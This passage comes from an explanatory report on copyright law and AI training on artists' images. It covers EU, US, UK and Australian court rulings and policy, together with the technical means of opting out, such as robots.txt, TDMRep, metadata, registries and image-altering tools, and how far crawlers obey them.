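Kneschke appealed, and in December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against him, holding that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research one. The court did not accept the agency's terms as a machine-readable refusal because Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret them in 2021, when LAION made its copy. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

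The illustrator would almost certainly lose the same case over her dragon. But the Hamburg judges ruled only on the copy LAION made to check a caption, not on the copies developers later made to train Stable Diffusion and other models. In the overview *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, Hollich, a manager at the licensing organisation Creative Commons, therefore sums up the case as a ruling about non-profit research bodies that build datasets. A company that trains a commercial model can't use the research exception and has to rely on Article 4, which doesn't apply if the rights holder has validly refused.

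### The first opinion from the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the directive means, received its first case on generative AI from Hungary, a dispute over news articles rather than images. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Like Company, which runs a news site about Lake Balaton, had reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins there. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, the response included the dimensions of a pool the article never mentioned. Like Company sued Google over such summaries and over training. A Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

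Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates general propose a solution, which the judges often follow but don't have to. Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical and advised the judges not to answer them. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his two reasons. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and Like Company was relying on a special right of press publishers that covers only the "online use" of their publications, which doesn't include training.

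Neither reason would necessarily stop an illustrator. Rijo notes that Like Company claimed no copyright in the articles, whereas the illustrator owns the copyright in her 200 pictures, which covers every kind of copying, online or not. If she found the address of her dragon picture in LAION's list, she would also have better evidence than Like Company had, though not proof. So Szpunar's comments on training in general, made after calling the questions hypothetical, matter more to artists than to Like Company.

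In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar takes the view that training involves copying, so it needs either permission or an exception, and that the text and data mining exception generally covers it. He warns in the introduction that on hypothetical matters he will sometimes give "a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases. He wrote about language models, but his reasoning concerns protected works in general, and AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) describes it as applying to images too.

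KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports the two limits that Szpunar stressed. Developers must not collect from obviously illegal sources such as piracy sites or get around technical protection, and they must respect refusals. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to refuse, and thinks that even a sentence in a site's terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. His view is closer to that of the Hamburg appeal judges than it seems, because they also asked what software could understand at the time of copying, so a sentence that failed in 2021 might be enough in 2026.

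Szpunar also applied the three-step test and concluded that it doesn't call for a narrower reading. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, lists the premises about markets in Szpunar's reasoning. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce what owners earn from it. He also holds that developers would face considerable costs if they had to negotiate with each owner, and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such.

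The remark about competition is unwelcome to illustrators, most of whom fear competition from the model. It is correct as far as it goes, since an illustrator has no claim against a studio that hires a cheaper painter, or against the painter. The licence market is a harder problem for Szpunar. If developers are already buying licences and free training would shrink that trade, an exception seems to take away a normal source of income, which the second step forbids. The cost of negotiating with each owner is a fair answer to this objection for billions of web pictures, where most owners would be difficult even to find, but a poor one for someone who fine-tunes a model on 32 illustrations by one person with a public email address.

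Schrepel objects that 18 of the opinion's 34 market premises cite nothing, though he adds that this doesn't make them wrong. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite mistake, a rash judgment that could push Europe towards an economy in which foreign multinationals license everything without creators' consent and without giving them a fair share of the money. The illustrator, for instance, might find that her portfolio site had sold a licence to her pictures under its terms.

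Google had also argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly agrees to their use in a chatbot's answers. According to Rijo, Szpunar rejected this. One of his reasons, which Schrepel quotes, is that Google's bots collect pages for both the chatbot and the search engine, so blocking them may affect whether the site shows up in searches. An artist who leaves a portfolio open so that art directors can find it is in much the same position. But rejecting implied consent changes little for training, because a developer who can rely on Article 4 doesn't need consent.

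AFP expected a judgment within about six months of the opinion. The judges may well decline to answer the training questions, as Szpunar advised, and national courts would then have his reasoning but no binding answer. If courts adopt his reasoning, anyone may copy the 200 portfolio pictures for training in the EU unless the illustrator, or the company that runs the site, has refused in a form that crawlers can read.

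### When the model remembers

The exception may not cover a work that the model can reproduce. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. *Text and data mining for AI training*, a review of recent cases by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reports that the court found two infringements, one because ChatGPT's models had memorised the lyrics and the other because the chatbot reproduced them for users. The judges thought that training a model that can reproduce works goes beyond analysing them, so the exception didn't apply.

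This ruling helps most artists less than it may appear to, because image models seldom memorise a picture that appears only once, like the dragon. The cover is more likely to be memorised, but the studio may own it. Artists whose work makes up an entire fine-tuning set have the strongest case under the Munich ruling, since a model trained on so few pictures is more likely to memorise them.

### Fair use in the United States

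American law has no special rule for text and data mining. A developer who copies a picture without permission can plead fair use, a defence that a court judges case by case, and it is the developer who has to prove it. The Copyright Act names four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part is;
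4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors together, so a developer can lose on two of them and still win. On the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose rather than merely replacing the original. The Supreme Court took a strict view of this in 2023. Andy Warhol had made a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine. The court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith despite Warhol's different style, because photographers also license portraits to magazines to illustrate stories about Prince.

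The second and third factors seem to favor our illustrator, because courts protect imaginative work more strongly than factual work and the developer copied the whole dragon. Neither factor tends to decide a case, though. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan entire books for a search engine because it could not have made them searchable otherwise, and a developer can make a similar argument about training. The outcome of her case would depend on the first and fourth factors.

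Three judges ruled on training in 2025, all in cases about text. In February, Stephanos Bibas found against Ross Intelligence, which had copied summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a competing search tool. Ross's tool didn't generate text, but it was meant to replace the product whose material it was trained on, which counted heavily against Ross on the fourth factor. Ross appealed.

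In June, Judge William Alsup ruled on a claim by three writers against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative." The writers complained that the model would produce a flood of competing books, and Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. His reply again compares training with human learning, and it is open to the same objections.

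Alsup separated the training from the way Anthropic had obtained the books. The company had bought and scanned many, which he allowed. It had also downloaded more than seven million from pirate libraries and kept them, and he held that this was not fair use, whatever Anthropic did with them later. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement compensated writers for pirated copies, after a ruling that the training itself was lawful, so it doesn't prove that AI companies must pay for training data, as is sometimes claimed. Developers can copy an online portfolio without using a piracy site, but an illustrator would have a comparable claim if a developer had taken her art pack from one.

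Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, ruled for Meta against 13 writers but took nearly the opposite view of the law. He thought that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can fill the market with competing works even if none of them resembles a particular book. Meta won because the writers had offered almost no evidence of this effect, which lawyers call market dilution. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm, because that would assume the writers had a right to charge them. Szpunar, by contrast, accepts that the licence market is real and that free training would reduce it, but still allows the training.

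Chhabria's reasoning suits illustrators better than novelists, because a studio that wants a swamp dragon for a loading screen often doesn't care who drew it, while a reader who loves a novelist may not accept a generated novel instead. But the artists would still need figures on commissions and prices from before and after image models became common. What artists have told reporters would not be enough.

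The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, reached a position close to Chhabria's in its May 2025 report on training, a month before either ruling. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. It considered non-commercial research most likely to qualify when the outputs don't reproduce the works. But it said a company that copies vast numbers of works to make competing material, especially after obtaining them illegally, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". The Office took market dilution seriously, and it counted lost licence fees as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It rejected the comparison with human learning, noting that a student has no right to copy a whole library to get an education. Courts may follow the report if it persuades them, but it doesn't bind them.

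### The artists' case and the studios' case

No American court had ruled on fair use for an image model when the three judges gave their decisions. The case most likely to settle the question for artists is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed in January 2023. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, the art site DeviantArt and the AI company Runway. In August 2024 the judge, William Orrick, let the main copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of the artists' work. He decided only that the claims were plausible enough to investigate.

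Judge Orrick set the current timetable on 28 September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The artists' first expert reports are due on 8 December. The hearing, which had already been moved from November 2026 to February 2027, will now take place on 29 September 2027. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant more delays, and he has not set a trial date.

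At that hearing, Orrick will consider class certification, which would let the named artists sue for everyone in the same position, and summary judgment, in which a judge decides a question without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute. Fair use could come up at summary judgment, as it did before Alsup and Chhabria. If Orrick certifies a class, our illustrator might be in it without hiring a lawyer. If he doesn't, a win for Andersen would give the illustrator a helpful precedent but no money.

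An artist might be left out of a class action because she hasn't registered her work. The owner of an American work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing, and Judge Orrick dismissed McKernan's copyright claim in 2023 because she hadn't. Foreign artists can sue without registering, but neither they nor American artists can normally claim statutory damages for an infringement that began before registration. These damages range from $750 to $30,000 a work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. They exposed Anthropic to a very large liability, and its settlement covered only books registered in time. Someone who posts 200 pictures online and registers none could claim only her actual losses and the developer's profits from her pictures. Both would be hard to prove and probably small, because one artist's pictures make almost no difference to a very large model.

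Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The Disney and Universal complaint shows images that Midjourney generated on request beside the studios' own characters, including Darth Vader and Shrek. The resemblance gives the studios a much easier argument than Andersen's, because a court could find that the outputs infringe without deciding whether training is fair use. Midjourney pleads fair use. Its founder, David Holz, told Forbes in 2022 that the company had not sought the consent of living artists, and that there was no real way to know where a hundred million images came from.

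A victory for the studios might help illustrators less than they hope. If the court rules only on the outputs, Midjourney could block the names and faces of famous characters and keep training on everyone's portfolios. Such a filter would not help the illustrator, because her dragon has no name that users would type. A ruling that training itself infringes would help her much more. Like Disney, game publishers whose characters appear in fan art could benefit from a ruling on outputs alone.

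### The United Kingdom

British law, as written, is stricter than EU law. It allows copying for text and data analysis only if the person copying has lawful access to the work and is doing non-commercial research. A company that downloads the illustrator's 200 pictures in Britain to train a commercial model needs her permission, even if she hasn't opted out.

British copyright law doesn't apply to copies made abroad, so it may not protect artists even when the company that trained on their work is British. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty, which licenses stock photographs, sued in London because Stability AI is a British company that had trained on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial in June 2025, since the evidence showed that the training had taken place on computers outside the country.

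Importing an "infringing copy" into the UK for business is also an infringement, and Getty kept its claim that Stable Diffusion was one. On 4 November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a model could count as an article even though it isn't a physical object. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point on trade marks, because early versions of the model had sometimes put Getty's watermarks on generated pictures.

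The Munich court ruled a week later that a model can contain copies. The two judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested, because GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce particular lyrics, while Getty's argument was about a whole model that mostly can't reproduce its training pictures. They do conflict on how to treat a fine-tuned image model, made abroad, that can reproduce the illustrations it was trained on, though neither court had such a case before it.

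Smith gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal her ruling on infringing copies. Hollich, who also covers Szpunar's opinion of November 2026, still gives Smith's ruling as the British position. If a higher court disagreed, anyone who distributed such a model in Britain could be liable, no matter where it was trained. The illustrator could then rely on Britain's strict rule even against developers who have never copied anything there.

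In December 2024 the government proposed loosening that rule. Its preferred option was an exception for commercial training that let rights holders opt out, much like Article 4. Musicians, writers and artists campaigned against it, and in 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to force AI companies to reveal their sources. Ministers defeated the amendments but had to accept a duty to report to Parliament. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The old law stays in force, which suits artists, but it doesn't cover training abroad.

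### Australia's refusal

Australia went further and ruled the exception out. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, asked whether the country should have one, and on 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced that it would not. Australia also has no general fair use defence. Its fair dealing rules permit copying only for listed purposes, such as study, criticism, parody and reporting the news, and training a commercial image model does not obviously fit any of them. So a developer who copies the illustrator's 200 pictures in Australia would need a licence.

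Such a refusal doesn't settle what existing defences cover. India also has fair dealing and no exception for commercial data mining, yet Hollich lists *ANI Media v. OpenAI*, a case brought by an Indian news agency, among the decisions that found training lawful. An Australian court could in theory reach the same conclusion.

Developers and their supporters say that such refusals hurt the countries that make them. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief financed by Meta, argues that restrictions make it legally risky to collect local material, leaving the country without models that represent its culture well. Biga admits that every rule shifts gains from one side to the other, and that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He also points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces. But that helps the owners of recognisable works such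 as Shrek far more than it helps an illustrator who loses commissions to a model that has never reproduced one of her pictures.

The refusal has a more practical weakness, which Getty ran into. A company can copy the portfolio in another country, train the model there and sell it to Australian studios. The EU has tried to prevent this with the AI Act. According to its preamble, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU should respect refusals under Article 4 even if they trained the models elsewhere. That duty protects only people who have refused, so an illustrator whose site carries a refusal that crawlers can read may have some protection against a model trained in California.

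## Opting out: how artists refuse training and how far the refusal reaches

An opt-out is a rule under which anyone may use a work unless its owner refuses. The EU's exception for text and data mining works this way. Consent requires someone to agree, whereas an opt-out treats silence as permission. When an artist stays silent, a developer can't tell whether they are glad to contribute, have never heard of image models, or meant to refuse and never got round to it.

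An opt-out could protect artists nearly as well as a consent rule if every artist knew about it, found it easy to use and could rely on developers to notice it. How close it comes depends on technical details such as where the refusal is stored and which program reads it.

### Where a refusal is stored and who reads it

Nearly everyone who refuses training does so in a site's robots.txt file. A crawler that follows the convention reads this file first and skips whatever is listed under its name. To keep out GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, the site's operator writes `User-agent: GPTBot` and below it `Disallow: /`, where the slash stands for the whole site. Nothing enforces the convention, which *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls an honour-based system.

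The operator addresses crawlers by name, so a refusal covers only the crawlers named in the file. Liu and colleagues counted 24 crawler names connected with AI. OpenAI alone has one for training, one for its search engine and one that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it. LAION built its list from Common Crawl, whose crawler is CCBot, so a file that blocked only GPTBot would not have kept the dragon off the list. Blocking CCBot also affects the archivists and researchers who use Common Crawl. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a successor to robots.txt, mentions the worry that publishers who want to stop commercial training are shutting out research too.

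An artist who blocked Google's crawler would also disappear from Google's search results. She can instead block the name Google-Extended in her site's robots.txt file. No crawler uses that name, and Google treats blocking it as a refusal of training only. In 2025 Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that lists purposes instead of names, such as `search=yes, ai-train=no`.

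The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, also works without naming individual crawlers. A community group at the web standards body W3C designed it so that owners could reserve their rights under the EU exception for text and data mining. The site's operator puts the reservation in a small file on the site, in the code of a page, or in the header, a few lines that a server sends with everything it delivers. The header is useful for pictures because a program that downloads an image directly receives the header without opening the page where the image appears.

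Robots.txt doesn't travel with a picture when someone copies it to another site, so an artist can attach the refusal to the picture file itself. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) describes two standards for this. IPTC, long used by photographers, has a "data mining" field for refusals. C2PA stores a signed history of how a picture was made, and the artist can add that she refuses training but allows other kinds of analysis. The developer has to open each file and look for the refusal. Many platforms, especially social ones, strip this metadata from uploaded pictures, so an artist who labels her picture may still publish an unlabelled copy.

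A registry keeps artists' refusals in a separate database, and developers check their lists of pictures against it before training. Spawning, a company that artists helped to found, ran the best-known one. Artists could search LAION's list for their pictures and mark them, and Stability AI promised in December 2022 to leave marked pictures out of its next model. LAION's entries are web addresses, so a mark by itself covers only the copy at that address. Newer designs compute a fingerprint, a short code based on the picture's appearance, so that a renamed or resized copy still matches. Spawning also proposed a file called ai.txt. Liu and colleagues explain that software reads it when a developer tries to download a picture, not when a crawler first finds the page, so an artist could refuse even after her picture's address had gone into a list.

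The "no AI" tag is a line in a page's code, first proposed by the art site DeviantArt. The ArtStation page selling *Wood and Bark Maker for NOMAD SCULPT*, a set of digital brushes, carries the line "NoAI, index", which opts the page out of AI use but lets search engines list it. A program that downloads pictures from a list of addresses never loads the page, so it doesn't read the tag. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

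All of these signals are meant to be read by software. The student who trained a model on Hollie Mengert's illustrations needed only 32 of them, few enough to save by hand, and someone who does that never requests robots.txt. In the EU, a valid refusal would still bind that person, even though they could easily miss it.

### What counts as machine-readable

The preamble to the EU directive lists metadata (notes of the kind just described) and a website's terms and conditions as examples of the "machine-readable means" by which owners can refuse. But terms and conditions are written in ordinary prose, which hardly any software could interpret in 2019, when the directive passed.

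The picture agency whose site LAION copied from had terms forbidding visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose, according to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a law firm's summary. The Hamburg appeal judges agreed that this covered LAION's download, even though the terms never mention data mining, but they rejected the refusal because of its form. According to Hannes Snellman, software has to be able to interpret a refusal, not merely detect it. The judges did not prescribe a format. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, reports that they called the question disputed, described the requirement as open to any technology, and named robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion.

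In October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court decided a case that Dutch news publishers had brought against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service that collects articles automatically. Gauci (2025) explains in *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* that the judges required a machine-readable refusal for anything freely available online. The publishers' robots.txt file was machine-readable, but it excluded only the big AI companies' bots, so the exception covered HowardsHome's bot.

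This is harsh on artists, who can't list a crawler by name before it exists. If the illustrator's portfolio site names GPTBot and CCBot, a start-up with a new crawler could rely on the Amsterdam ruling and copy all 200 pictures. The site could exclude every crawler with an asterisk, but then art directors would no longer find her through a search engine. TDMRep or a Content Signals line would suit her better, because neither depends on a list of names.

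National laws also differ. Germany recognises a refusal for online works only in machine-readable form, and Poland also requires metadata. Slovakia's law does not specify a form, but its courts must interpret it in light of the directive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in Kneschke's case for September 2026 and is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Its judgment could replace the Hamburg test, at least in Germany.

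Gauci argues that accepting only machine-readable refusals would favour big publishers who can afford to encode them, while accepting any refusal in plain language would leave developers with too much to read. He suggests requiring machine-readable refusals on the open web and accepting plain language for material behind a login or a payment. One sentence in the store's terms would then be enough to refuse training on the illustrator's art pack, since buyers have to accept those terms anyway. For her portfolio, she would still depend on whoever writes the site's code.

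### What the EU asks of developers

The European Commission approved a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that shows how developers can meet their duty under the AI Act to respect refusals. Companies that sign it commit to obeying robots.txt and, as SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) explains, other suitable machine-readable protocols. Refusals in other appropriate forms remain valid under the code, and following it does not by itself mean a company has complied with copyright law. In July 2026 the Commission repeated, in a reply published by the European Parliament (2026), that developers need authorisation for works whose owners have opted out.

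"Other suitable protocols" is vague, so the Commission asked developers and rights holders which ones everyone could accept. That consultation closed on 23 January 2026. The Commission plans to publish a list and, according to CMS, to update it at least every two years. Lawenda notes that it had not published the list by October 2026. Until it does, an artist who chooses TDMRep can't be sure that a developer who has signed the code will look for it.

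A list of protocols wouldn't solve the deeper problem that the signals mean different things. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains robots.txt, is working on a proposed common vocabulary. Paul Keller, who helps edit it, reported in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* in December 2025 that the draft had shrunk to two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and that participants weren't close to agreeing on either. Cloudflare had three categories, and a group of mostly American publishers had released a protocol with six. An artist's refusal of "foundation model production" would cover a company that trains a base model, but it isn't obvious that it would cover somebody who fine-tunes an existing model on a single illustrator's work.

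The Commission has also looked at registries. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that a study it ordered found existing opt-outs fragmented and often ineffective, and favoured an EU registry based on fingerprints. The registry would not hold the works, sell licences or decide who owns what. The study points to an international standard for fingerprints, the ISCC, and here it runs into a technical objection. Balan and colleagues write that the standard's picture fingerprint relies on a method decades old and has only 64 binary digits. For *n* different pictures, the chance that at least two share a fingerprint is about

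*P*(*n*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*²/2⁶⁵)

which reaches 50% at five billion pictures and about 60% at the size of LAION's list. That sounds worse than it is. If fingerprints were random, the formula would imply about one accidental match in the whole list, which would hardly matter. But they aren't random, because the method struggles to distinguish pictures that differ only slightly, so real mistakes would be more common. A false match costs a developer one picture it could have used, which is a small price. A registry that missed altered copies would do the illustrator more harm, and a purchaser of the technology should test for that first.

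### ArtStation makes refusal the default

ArtStation introduced its NoAI tag in December 2022, during the protests on its homepage, and left it off by default. Kotaku's *ArtStation responds to AI controversy, makes things worse* (2022) quotes the company's reasons. ArtStation thought artists should be free to decide, and it did not want to become "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research and commercialization". Copyright law alone would govern untagged work, which in the EU meant that anyone could train on it.

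In August 2026 Epic Games sold ArtStation to KitBash, a company that sells 3D models. Early in September the new owners reversed the default. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the tag now applies to every new and existing project, and that artists who are happy for AI companies to use their work can switch it off. ArtStation is also working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, while search engines can still list the portfolios. ArtStation says in its policy that it will not sell or license members' work to AI companies and has no agreement that lets them scrape it.

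Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, describes professional artists' reaction as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", because AI companies would have scraped the site for three years by then. This is probably right, though the site had some protection in the meantime. When Liu and colleagues examined ArtStation, it already showed automated visitors a CAPTCHA, even though its robots.txt did not refuse any AI crawler.

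In *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, written for Creative Bloq, Foley (2026) identified the question the company did not want to answer, which is why it doesn't ban AI art. Some artists think a ban would be the easier solution. ArtStation still accepts pictures made with AI tools if the uploader has the right to publish them, and requires a label only on products in its marketplace. A ban would not stop crawlers, so it is no substitute for the new default. But the present rules fit together awkwardly, because ArtStation refuses to let AI companies train on its members' pictures while hosting the output of models whose developers never asked those members for permission.

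### How many sites refuse

In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on Common Crawl's recent lists and reached 3,445,751 sites. Only 45,837, or 1.3%, refused AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the refusals were in robots.txt. TDMRep, the protocol built for refusing, appeared on between one and 173 domains per country.

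These figures are somewhat too low because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. Sites that block its crawler rarely appear on its lists, so a count based on those lists tends to miss the sites that refused most effectively. To measure the gap, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete Slovak register. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

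One Czech company, the online-shop platform Shoptet, accounts for 78% of the Czech refusals and 70% of the Slovak ones, because in August or September 2026 it started writing `ai-train=no` into its customers' files unless they changed the setting. Between 60% and 67% of its shops in its three main countries carry the line. At the Polish platform IdoSell, which also refuses by default, the share is 95%. Most people keep the platform's default, and where owners have to switch on a refusal themselves, at most 2.1% have done so.

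In the five countries Lawenda studied, popular sites refuse between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them after their owners had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. For publishers that can make such deals, a refusal is partly an opening position in a negotiation, whereas an illustrator with 200 pictures has nobody to negotiate with.

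Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists, whom they reached through professional networks, so people who worry about AI are probably overrepresented. More than 97% wanted some way to block crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it. The researchers then checked 1,182 personal sites of members of two American artists' associations. Most of the hosting companies these artists used did not let them edit the file. Squarespace offered a simple switch, which 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned on.

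At least part of the gap between 75% and 17% comes from artists not knowing about the switch and from its wording, which contained a promise that AI companies wouldn't scan the site but no mention of robots.txt. The gap therefore doesn't prove that artists care less than they say. Artists also used the switch far more than other people do. Only 0.19% of the Squarespace sites in Lawenda's five countries had it on, though the comparison is rough because the countries and years differ.

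### Whether crawlers obey

To test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up two small websites. The file on one barred all crawlers, and the file on the other barred AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited without prompting. Seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but crawled the pages anyway. OpenAI's assistant crawler visited once without reading the file, but obeyed it when the researchers tested it deliberately.

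They also tested 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for apps inside ChatGPT. Only one obeyed, and 20 never requested the file. Fetching a page to answer somebody's question isn't training, though a company could train on the conversation later. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites another experiment that also found that obedience varies with the type of bot.

So the big companies' declared training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, although 77% of the surveyed artists who hadn't heard of it doubted that AI companies would respect it. But an experiment like this recognises crawlers by their declared names and known network addresses, so a disguised crawler would look like an ordinary visitor. At least one case has been documented. In August 2025, as *terms.txt* recounts, Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks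 to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

*There will definitely have to be some sort of restriction* (Kerr, 2026) describes how increasingly sophisticated AI bots knocked the Game UI Database offline. The site collects screenshots of menus and other game interfaces for reference. Its founder, Edd Coates, told the trade site Vertical Slice in October 2026 that "there will definitely have to be some sort of restriction". The downtime alone does not prove that the bots ignored a refusal, since even crawlers that follow a site's rules can overwhelm a small site. It does show that data collection can harm a free public archive before any dispute over copyright begins.

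Website operators who don't want to rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt can block them at the network level, so that the server refuses to deliver the page. 404 Media reports that Patreon blocks known training crawlers this way but still admits search engine crawlers. Blocking is stronger than a robots.txt request, but it works only on crawlers the operator can identify, and it can't separate search from training when one crawler does both. Liu and colleagues therefore advise operators to use it together with robots.txt.

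### Five copies of every picture

Suppose each of the illustrator's 200 pictures appears on her portfolio site, on ArtStation, on Pinterest, in a blogger's review and on a free wallpaper site, for a total of 1,000 copies. She changes a setting on her portfolio site that adds a training refusal to its robots.txt. The refusal covers the 200 copies on that site, a fifth of the total. But a developer needs only one copy of each picture, so if the wallpaper site has no refusal, all 200 pictures may still end up in the training data.

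Even with better odds on the other sites, many pictures would still get in. If each of the four other copies has an independent 90% chance of staying out, all four stay out for about 66% of pictures (0.9⁴), or some 131 of the 200. At 50% each, the share falls to one in sixteen, or 12 to 13 pictures. Real copies aren't independent, and if a platform refuses on behalf of all its members, everything on it stays out together. But ordinary sites refuse so rarely that a picture that has spread to several of them will almost certainly be available somewhere.

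An opt-out can fail artists even within a single platform. Girdwood (2026) reports in *Pinterest's doubling down on Generative AI threatens to alienate tabletop artists* that Pinterest will train generative models on pictures users have already uploaded. Users can opt out, but this fails for artists because other users re-pin their pictures. According to Pinsent Masons, respondents to a British government consultation on an opt-out rule raised the same problem, objecting that individuals and small businesses could not possibly opt out across every platform and copy.

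It is unclear whether a refusal in one place legally covers copies elsewhere. The exception lets the owner reserve the right in a work, which suggests that one refusal could be enough. But a crawler on the wallpaper site cannot detect a reservation on the portfolio site, and courts want a refusal that software can act on. The Hamburg appeal judges attributed the agency's refusal to Kneschke, so a company that shows an artist's work under contract can refuse on the artist's behalf. Lawenda still considers it an open question whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision, which affects everyone on ArtStation who never changed the setting. Of all the signals, only a fingerprint registry is designed to cover the five copies at once.

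### Refusing after the fact

A refusal affects only the steps towards training that have not happened yet. If the illustrator changes robots.txt today, a crawler that obeys it will skip her site on its next visit. A file like ai.txt or a registry can exclude a picture that is already on a list but that the developer hasn't downloaded. Once a model is trained, no signal affects it, because developers can't remove a single picture from it. ArtStation's change applies to old pictures, but it doesn't affect copies already made.

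A refusal's legal effect, like its technical effect, depends on when the pictures are copied. The Hamburg judges went by the software of 2021, so a better refusal in 2026 would not have helped Kneschke. An artist might do better against a developer who trains a new model on pictures of hers it already has, because training makes further copies and she has refused by then. The developer would reply that it collected the pictures lawfully. Neither argument seems to have been tested, and the answer affects most of the pictures on the web, which were online before these signals existed.

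Artists who don't trust signals can alter the pictures themselves. Glaze makes small changes, barely visible to people, that cause a model fine-tuned on the pictures to learn the artist's style incorrectly. Nightshade uses similar changes to teach a model false associations between words and images. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 71% of the 169 artists who had taken some action against AI used Glaze, many more than used any opt-out signal. Šarčević and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found more papers on this kind of alteration than on any other protection. However, researchers have found ways to remove both tools' changes or train around them, and an artist can't improve the protection on a copy that someone has already downloaded. The tools may still deter a casual imitator, but they aren't reliable enough to justify posting a picture that the artist would otherwise keep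 offline.

### The case for opt-outs

The best argument for an opt-out is the one developers make, that they can't negotiate over billions of pictures. If it took one minute to find the owner of a picture and get an answer, LAION's 5.85 billion entries would take about 49,000 working years. A program can check a robots.txt file in a fraction of a second. An opt-out also keeps available the many pictures whose owners don't care, such as holiday snapshots they have forgotten posting. A consent rule would exclude these along with the pictures of artists who object. The loss could be serious for smaller cultures. Lawenda points out that the defaults of a few platforms already affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian material remains for training.

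The argument holds only if people who don't opt out usually don't mind, and the evidence on artists is against that. Most artists surveyed wanted to refuse training, and most hadn't heard of the main way to do it. The argument is more convincing for the general public, whom nobody has surveyed. That is a reason to treat platforms for professional artists differently from the rest of the web, as ArtStation has in effect done. Its members can still allow training, and developers can still easily check each member's choice in the page's code.

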